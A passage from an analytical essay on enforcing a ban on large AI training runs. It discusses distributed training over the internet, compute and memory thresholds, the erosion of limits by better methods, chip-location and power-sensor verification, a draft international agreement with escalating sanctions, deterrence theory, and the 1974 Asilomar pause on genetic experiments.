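The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better models with Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total, *m*, of earlier changes, so that the weights continue to move in directions that have helped before. In its usual form:

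m_new = μ*m* + Δ

θ_new = θ − α(Δ + μm_new)

Here α sets the size of the update and μ sets how much of the past to keep.

The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of *H*. With *H* = 500, the 72-billion-weight model would need 200 exchanges in 100,000 steps. At 19 minutes each, they would take less than three days in total.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, so their average may be worse than a single well-coordinated model. The original experiments showed little sign of this problem. Eight sites that communicated every 500 steps produced a slightly better model than ordinary training with the same data and compute. But that model had only 150 million weights, and the largest in the paper had 400 million.

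*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models of up to 10 billion weights. The penalty, meaning the increase in prediction error over ordinary training, grew with the number of copies and shrank with the size of the model. With eight copies, it was 3.9% for a model of 35 million weights but only 1.1% for one of 2.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the penalty for eight sites is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute. Naively extending that result to 10,000 sites suggests that they would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. That would be expensive but not impossible for a developer with no legal alternative.

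Engineers have since reduced the traffic further by rounding the changes to fewer digits, sending only the largest ones, or sending the model in pieces while training continues. All this weakens one proposed safeguard, a cap on the speed at which AI chips can communicate with chips outside a small group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using such caps only alongside measures that track or limit total compute.

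### What scattered runs have produced

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an early demonstration that the method works over the open internet. The model had 10 billion weights and was weak even for its size. Training used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging their changes to the weights.

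*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used about eight times as much compute and was far more successful. Sites trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update more than 146-fold, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step. Communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system checked each contribution and paid for useful ones. At least 70 participants took part, about 17 at any one time.

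The table compares the main internet runs with two models trained in ordinary clusters. The compute figures are based on the usual approximation of six operations per weight for each training token (a word or piece of a word). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and WinoGrande tests common-sense reading. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and 50% on WinoGrande.

| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | WinoGrande |
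|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 63.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 57.0% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 75.9% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B, which was trained on scattered machines, roughly matches models trained on ordinary clusters with similar compute, such as LLaMA-2-70B. This is good evidence that scattered training no longer ruins a model of this size, though the models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scattering. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023 and was well behind the best models even then.

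Each participant had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are faster than H100s and cost more, so hobbyists with gaming computers couldn't take part. Based on the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report, the run needed about 80 days of continuous training. At the same pace, the network would take five and a half months to reach 10²⁴ operations and about 45 years to reach 10²⁶.

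In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles let each group of chips train at its own pace. A central program merges updates from the groups that are ready without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

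The team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even with software that let it continue on fewer chips. Decoupled DiLoCo, with eight groups, spent 88%, and the resulting models scored about the same. The method also worked with two generations of chip in one run. The largest model in these tests had only nine billion weights, so the results are stronger evidence about reliability than about frontier training.

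Google, which owns many data centres, does this research to keep training through breakdowns and to use its old chips, not to evade a ban. A law restricting research on scattered training, as Barnett suggests, would therefore also restrict some ordinary engineering.

Post-training may be easier to scatter than pre-training. When developers reward a model for correct answers, most of the work is generating attempts, which separate machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The training may not have improved the model, which seemed to do worse in later tests than the one it started from. Prime Intellect then trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. If a company that exists to promote scattered training prefers a cluster when it can get one, most developers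 will too.

### The gap to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs on scattered machines had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink about fourfold each year and close in about five years (Epoch AI estimates five and a half).

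I would be wary of the 20-fold trend, because it started from tiny experiments.

The compute used in the largest public run rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. Frontier compute grew at least as fast, so the gap may not be closing, though two runs can't establish a trend.

The supply of willing participants also limits the size of scattered training runs. Epoch AI compared scattered training with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At the project's peak, those computers could in theory have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. The real figure would be lower because much of that hardware would be badly suited to training. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent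 on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Epoch AI concludes that scattered networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The range is wide mostly because of the difference between volunteers and paid participants. A ban might raise payments if people wanted a forbidden model badly enough, but it would also make many owners of expensive servers afraid to take part.

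### What scattering does to a compute law

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish an organisation that trains across its own distant data centres from a community that pools machines with no one in charge. The distinction matters because a government can give orders to an organisation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, but both companies remained easy to find and regulate.

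A law aimed at companies mainly needs a correct way to count compute. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run among several cloud providers, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. A legislature can forbid compute structuring by defining a run as all the training that contributes to one model. Enforcing that definition is harder because providers would have to share information about their customers.

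A community network might have no owner whom a court could order to stop. But no training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and Covenant-72B still depended on central services. Its participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator chose which updates to use. A government could have put pressure on Cloudflare or the validator.

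Kryś and colleagues also stress that spreading a training run across scattered machines doesn't reduce the compute it needs. Someone still has to obtain the chips, so export controls and chip tracking keep most of their value.

### A memory limit for small clusters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates what a rich developer could do with many such groups over about two years. Rahman works at the same institute as Scher and Barnett, so the paper criticizes a colleague's proposal rather than arguing against bans.

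| Total training compute | Unmonitored sites | Hardware cost | Compute one cluster would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | About 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ |

In the first row, two groups of 16 chips can reach 10²⁴ operations largely because their owner is willing to wait; clever algorithms contribute little. Scattering the chips becomes very wasteful in the lower rows. At 10²⁶ operations, the developer would spend several times what an ordinary cluster costs, and the cluster could train an equally good model with a fifth of the compute.

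These results come from a simulation. Rahman based its main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extended them to thousands of sites. He considers the general finding sound but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may be optimistic for the largest runs.

Much of the waste comes from a shortage of memory. A site that can hold only a small model has to train it on far more text than is efficient, and the model learns less from each extra page. The alternative is to split a larger model between sites, which brings back the problem of slow links. But the 16-chip rule is based only on processing speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still have a lot of memory.

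Rahman therefore proposes a second limit. A cluster would have to register if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its processing speed was under the first limit. He estimates that this would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more.

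The extra cost would hardly deter a company that could afford $31 million. The extra sites would be a bigger obstacle, since each needs premises, electricity and people to maintain it.

Rahman expects the limit to affect few ordinary users, because a standard server with eight older chips has only 640 gigabytes of memory. More users will be affected as buyers replace their equipment. Eight chips of the B200's generation have about 1,500 gigabytes and the speed of roughly 18 H100s, so one new server would exceed both limits. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register. This would help enforcement, but regulators would have to track many more universities and small companies than a reader might expect from the phrase "16 H100s".

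### How better methods erode a threshold

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes *C* operations to develop today, and that better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years it takes *C* / *g*ᵗ. The time until the requirement has fallen by a factor *F* is:

*t* = ln *F* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the law forbids runs above 10²⁴, developers could lawfully reach it once the requirement had fallen 100-fold. A 500-fold fall would bring it within reach of 16 H100s running for a year.

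| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Time for a 100-fold fall | Time for a 500-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 15.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

A regulator can respond by lowering the limit, but at *g* = 3 it would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep the law equally effective. The law would gradually cover university laboratories and then groups of chips too small to monitor. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

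Barnett cites estimates of *g* ranging from 3, at which a ban would work for years, to 60, at which it would fail almost immediately. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers count different things. Rahman uses a figure of 3, which covers only pre-training. A broader estimate can include better post-training, or the savings from distillation, some of which would disappear under a ban.

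Estimates of *g* also depend on the choice of test, so two researchers comparing the same pair of models could reach different answers. Covenant-72B used about 40% less compute than LLaMA-2-70B. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, which suggests that methods had improved since 2023, but clearly lower on WinoGrande, which suggests otherwise. Neither result is a fair estimate of *g*, because training on scattered machines may have reduced Covenant-72B's quality.

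Some improvements also save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a rate of improvement measured on frontier models may overstate what a small group could achieve with a few dozen chips.

### Whether progress would slow under a ban

A ban on large training runs would probably slow the search for better methods. Developers often can't tell whether an idea works at scale until they try it, and investors would have less reason to pay for research that nobody could lawfully use in a frontier model.

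The history of DiLoCo suggests that the slowdown would only be partial. Its inventors worked with models of at most 400 million weights. The 10-billion-weight model that Charles and colleagues used to check their predictions took about 10²² operations to train, and Covenant-72B took less than 5 × 10²³. A law that banned only training runs above 10²⁴ operations would have allowed all of this work.

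Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty *g* would fall from 3 to 1.5, which would make a 100-fold margin last more than 11 years. He chose the figure after corresponding with the people who drafted the agreement, and no experiment supports it. If it is roughly right, though, slowing research would prolong a ban's effectiveness more than any plausible change in the threshold would.

Slower progress would also make long secret runs more attractive. Today a run that lasts for years is pointless, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

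*T* = 1 / (*h* + *s* + *i*)

where *h*, *s* and *i* are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates *T* is about four and a half months. Under his assumptions for a treaty it is about two years, so an evader could use fewer chips for longer.

Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and would be hard to verify in a country that refused to cooperate. Interviews would also miss research by AI systems. If existing models could find better methods on their own, running them might make the threshold less effective even if nobody trained a model above it.

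### Who could do it, and when others would notice

Volunteer and paid networks can already train models that would have been respectable in 2023. They might soon pass 10²⁴ operations in a single training run, but 10²⁶ is far beyond them. A network that recruits strangers can't keep its existence secret, so a government would have more trouble stopping it than finding it, especially if the participants live in many countries.

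A company could do more, because it can buy its own chips and trust its own staff. By Rahman's figures, a company with tens of millions of dollars could reach 10²⁵ operations at a few dozen small sites. A run four times larger would need hundreds of sites and over $400 million. Rahman expects purchases of that size by a private firm in a market economy to be easy to detect, and anyone who installs or repairs the machines might report the project. The coordination a private company needs therefore probably becomes conspicuous somewhere between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

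A state has less need for thousands of tiny sites, since it can keep inspectors out of military bases and punish employees who talk. Spreading the chips across several sites would still let it avoid building one enormous data centre. If it divided 30,000 H100s among ten sites, each site would draw about four megawatts, well below the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's data centre bill. Other governments would have to detect the project by noticing that chips were missing, rather than by spotting the buildings.

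Legislators therefore face a tradeoff in setting the limit. A threshold of 10²⁴ gives more protection against better methods than one of 10²⁶, but a developer could exceed it with two small sites and less than $2 million of hardware, leaving very little visible evidence.

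## Detecting and punishing violations

Governments could enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations only if they knew where nearly all AI chips were and what their owners did with them. Scher and colleagues published the fullest plan for this, a draft agreement, in November 2025. No government has adopted it, but it is detailed enough to show which parts of enforcement would be easy and which might fail.

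### The draft agreement

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Prohibited above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10²³ operations |
| Unmonitored clusters | No more than the speed of 16 H100s or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory |
| Larger clusters | Declared and moved to monitored sites within 120 days |
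| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspections of suspicious sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in any country |
| Leaving the agreement | 12 months' notice, and surrender or destruction of large clusters |

Older models get a stricter limit because by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and published the weights of many. Governments couldn't stop people from running those models, but they might be able to stop people from improving them much. The memory limit matches the one Rahman proposed.

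A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

Owners would still own their chips. Most data centres with over 10,000 H100s could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. If inspectors couldn't confirm what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

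The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Companies in those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but a country that wanted its own chips would have a strong reason to join.

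The deadline for large clusters looks unrealistic. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit, but under its own timetable, finding all those with between 16 and 100 H100s would take about two years. Many countries would be in breach by the fifth month without intending to cheat.

### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for finding hidden clusters in another country. The ratings are their judgements, not test results.

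| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | Little | Little |
| Electricity monitoring | High | Little | Little | Little |
| Monitoring the black market | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |
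| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some |

Sales records are a good place to start because Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes most of them. Inspectors can compare what a company bought with what it declared and ask it to explain any difference. But sales records miss smuggled chips, and China alone may have several hundred thousand of those. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals for a global register of chip serial numbers. A register would make it easier to notice when chips go missing, but it wouldn't help recover those that disappeared before it began.

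Satellites can photograph large data centres, their substations and the heat they give off. Smaller ones are harder to identify by their power use. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, but 1,000 draw only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. Aluminium smelters also use huge amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting them to check that nobody has secretly converted them into data centres.

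*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. A developer can divide a training run among many sites, so a search could find several of them and still miss the project.

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves. They could start immediately, and seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include inspections. But inspectors have to know where to look, and the host has to let them in.

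That second condition is a serious weakness in the draft. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve any inspection of a suspicious site. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would also give the country time to move equipment. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies and giving them all the information that inspectors collect.

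### Checking where a chip is

A chip that can answer messages over the internet could help confirm its own location. A trusted server sends it a question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is:

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

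The chip may be much closer, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious inspector who couldn't rule out a radio link would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a company in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in any Chinese province, because the nearest is almost 2,000 kilometres away, too far for a signal to travel there and back in that time. But it could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Timing the chip's replies to servers in several cities would narrow the area.

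The check depends on a secret digital key that proves which chip is responding. If someone extracted the key, another machine could respond in the chip's place. Current chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a determined government, and owners of chips already in use could refuse to install the necessary software. Barnett therefore wants new chips that can't work unless they regularly confirm their location.

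*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls location checks "novel", but rates inspections as established and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. Location checks are the least intrusive of the three, because nobody has to enter the data centre. The Chip Security Act would require them for exports, which would give governments some experience with them before having to rely on them in a treaty.

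### Checking what a chip is doing

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could ask the owner to declare how it used its chips, check the declarations, and confirm that those uses left too little chip time for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify* calls this "compute accounting".

The accounting has to be very precise if the limit is low. In 100 days, 30,000 H100s could complete only one run of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors could rule out such a run by accounting for a small part of the chips' work. They would need to account for more than 99% of the work to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations.

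*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A violator would look for the part of the system that is easiest to defeat, so every part needs a reliable check.

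| Method | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether chips are present, connected and switched on | Available now |
| Power and current sensors | Whether a chip's electrical behaviour fits its declared work | Prototypes |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the owner's account is accurate | Proposed; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Devices on network links | What data the chips exchange | Proposed |
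| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing, but they hinder large training runs | Proposed; mostly uses existing technology |
| Monitoring built into chips | What programs a chip runs and how many operations it performs | Basic security features exist; secure monitoring is only proposed |

The best recent results come from electrical sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. A monitor fitted only to recordings of permitted work (idling and running a finished model) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that interrupted permitted work, typically within three seconds.

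This kind of monitor has the advantage of not needing an example of every disguise. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites, programs learned from labelled examples to recognise training. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but detection fell as low as 43% for one disguise that hadn't been in the examples. In one of the studies, an additional test restored detection to at least 98%.

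The method in Kimpson's experiment is still far from ready for treaty inspections. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by responding only when alarms came from many chips at once, but nobody has shown how well that would work.

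Kimpson also found that if the owner corrupts the recordings of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor by running some training themselves, which exposes some failures but not all.

Inspectors could get more detail by recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. The records would be evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to work out whether it was allowed. Monitoring inside the chip would reveal the most, but the owner would have to trust that the chip's designer hadn't added a way to steal the owner's secrets.

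*Mechanisms to Verify* says most of these approaches need years of research before they can be used. In the meantime, giving inspectors more access could often make up for worse technology. An inspector who can enter a building and see that the chips have no power doesn't need an advanced sensor, though the owner can't use the chips while they're off.

Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. About 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform 10²⁵ operations, so the system fits a limit of 10²⁵ much better than one of 10²⁴. Governments that chose the lower limit would depend more on finding small clusters and on reports from people who know about them.

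### People who know about a violation

A secret project needs researchers, engineers and electricians, and any of them might report it. The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that barred them from reporting, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues expect some participants to come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves.

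Companies would find it hard to stop employees from reporting violations, since employees can resign and talk to the authorities. A state, however, can select loyal staff, divide the work so that few people understand it, and threaten relatives who stay behind. For this reason, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. That seems a better judgement than that of Scher and colleagues, who rate the programmes highly at every cluster size.

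Interviews with researchers have a similar limitation. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could plausibly interview this smaller group every year. But the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, which protects researchers from abuse but also gives them a good reason not to accuse that government.

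Research is harder to monitor than training because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Inspectors would look for indirect evidence, such as a declared training run that uses an unfamiliar method. They could also search conversations with AI models for forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that many companies already scan conversations for other misuse, so adding a category would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covered every conversation.

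### From fines to force

Within each country, national law would punish companies and individuals, with fines and prison terms like those in the bills before Congress. Between countries, the draft's measures become harsher roughly in this order:

1. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. The Executive Council demands more monitoring, or the surrender of AI hardware.
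3. Members impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. Members sabotage the project with cyberattacks or seize its chips.
5. As a last resort, they attack the hardware with military force.

The first step could be too slow to stop a training run already under way. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, before the accused country had to acknowledge the complaint. Enforcement would mostly depend on keeping unmonitored clusters small beforehand or preventing the violator from using the finished model.

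The Executive Council's consensus rule would also protect its two members from formal punishment. If American officials accused China of cheating, China could block a finding against itself. The draft therefore lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence without the council's prior approval. The attacker would have to explain its target publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own conduct.

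Scher and colleagues base the right to use force on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about how far it allows them to act before an attack. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A treaty could record its members' consent to the use of force against them, but not the consent of countries that never joined.

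Baker and colleagues add that countries could respond to a violation by breaking the same rule themselves. This can work in a trade agreement, but in a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe, it would mean starting a second dangerous project.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain countries that have not signed any agreement. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government would have less reason to seek a decisive advantage through AI if it expected rivals to disrupt the project, as they argue rivals would, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres.

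The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the theory that neither nuclear superpower would attack if the other could still retaliate. Critics think the comparison is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a rival would have to detect an AI project before it succeeded and decide that it was dangerous enough to justify an attack. Companies improve models gradually, and nobody has agreed on a threshold.

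Sabotage may also only delay a project. Bombing a data centre destroys its chips, but the developer may have copied the weights elsewhere. Governments that feared an attack would have good reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would make both sabotage and verification harder.

The threat of a strike is most believable against a weak country with one large data centre, and much less so against the United States or China, because either could respond with nuclear weapons. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrict their own AI industry would probably also act against a violator. That may be true of sanctions, but it doesn't follow that they would risk a nuclear war over ambiguous evidence.

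A treaty could make deterrence more stable by defining the forbidden activity and giving an accused country a chance to explain. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. Such switches would be less violent than bombs, but each country would have to trust that the other wouldn't use them in an unrelated crisis and that hackers couldn't trigger them.

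### Surveillance, sovereignty and concentrated power

Registering chips, tracking researchers and scanning conversations would give governments powers they could abuse. An official could use a safety inspection to harass a critic or pass a company's secrets to a competitor. The threat of surveillance might also discourage scientists from lawful research that resembles banned research.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing without an agreement carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They expect that if someone did build a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They recommend narrow powers, openness about how officials use those powers, and shared international control.

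The strength of this reply depends largely on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept intrusive inspections to avoid it, but someone who thinks it is remote would be giving up privacy now to prevent a danger that may never come. Better training methods would also make the problem worse, since authorities would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues themselves say that monitoring consumers' computers would be morally undesirable.

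Technology could reduce some of the intrusion. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that would examine a company's confidential code and data but release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The British government's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues would also exempt small clusters and require several parties to approve any use of a remote switch. They warn that better lie detectors, which might make interviews more useful, could be abused.

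Sovereignty is a harder problem at military sites, because a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that runs its weapons or intelligence systems, even if it has nothing to hide about AI. The draft would allow less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and a country that wanted to cheat would benefit most from an exemption for military data centres.

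The draft also concentrates power in the United States and China, which could change the agreement without a vote by the other members. A country that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters and could still face an attack if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI, and that the two countries could admit others. This is a realistic account of power, but India or France might reasonably ask why it should accept inspections under rules it can't help change.

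### The US-China talks

None of this could start without the United States and China, whose talks are at a much earlier stage. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

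A channel for incidents could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit training or let either country inspect the other's chips. Scher and colleagues imagine an agreement developing in stages, starting with joint declarations and communication channels. The countries would then exchange information about data centres and large training runs, and only later negotiate a ban. The September announcement falls near the beginning of that sequence.

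### Options that governments could lose

Slow diplomacy is risky for supporters of a ban because enforcement may become harder in the meantime. Barnett identifies 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how reversible each would be.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; radically cheaper approaches to AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities through more computing during use; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and spread without people |
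| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; spread of chip production; effective scattered training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a US-China war |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; lack of believable punishments |

Most of the political obstacles are in the bottom row, and the most permanent technical ones are in the top row. A new government can accept inspectors that its predecessor refused, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method or collect every copy of a model. So a government that waits until a ban is politically possible may no longer be able to enforce it.

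The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad. It includes models that could cause disaster directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. People will disagree about whether a particular model qualifies, and Barnett accepts that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. His argument supports acting early, but governments can't use it to work out how much time they have.

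Some of the preparations Barnett recommends would be worthwhile even if that government never adopted a ban. To enforce existing export controls, officials need to know where chips are, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using those controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. Barnett would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. That would leave more of the world's chips in large data centres, where inspectors could find them.

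## How earlier technology bans were kept or evaded

No government has enforced a ban on training AI, but scientists and governments have restricted other technologies, with very different results. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause certain genetic experiments, and there is no known violation. The Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons and violated it for 14 years before any outsider had firm evidence. Much of the difference comes from what a violator could gain and how easily others could see the activity.

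### A pause that biologists kept

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that they could cut and join DNA and copy it inside bacteria. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer viruses or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, although it restricted their own technique.

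No law backed the request, but the field was small, and many who might have done the experiments heard about the letter from colleagues before it was published. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Daniel Nathans outlined the letter's recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in May, where the audience generally agreed with them. Twelve scientists working in Western Europe and Israel then asked the European Molecular Biology Organization to consider the risks urgently.

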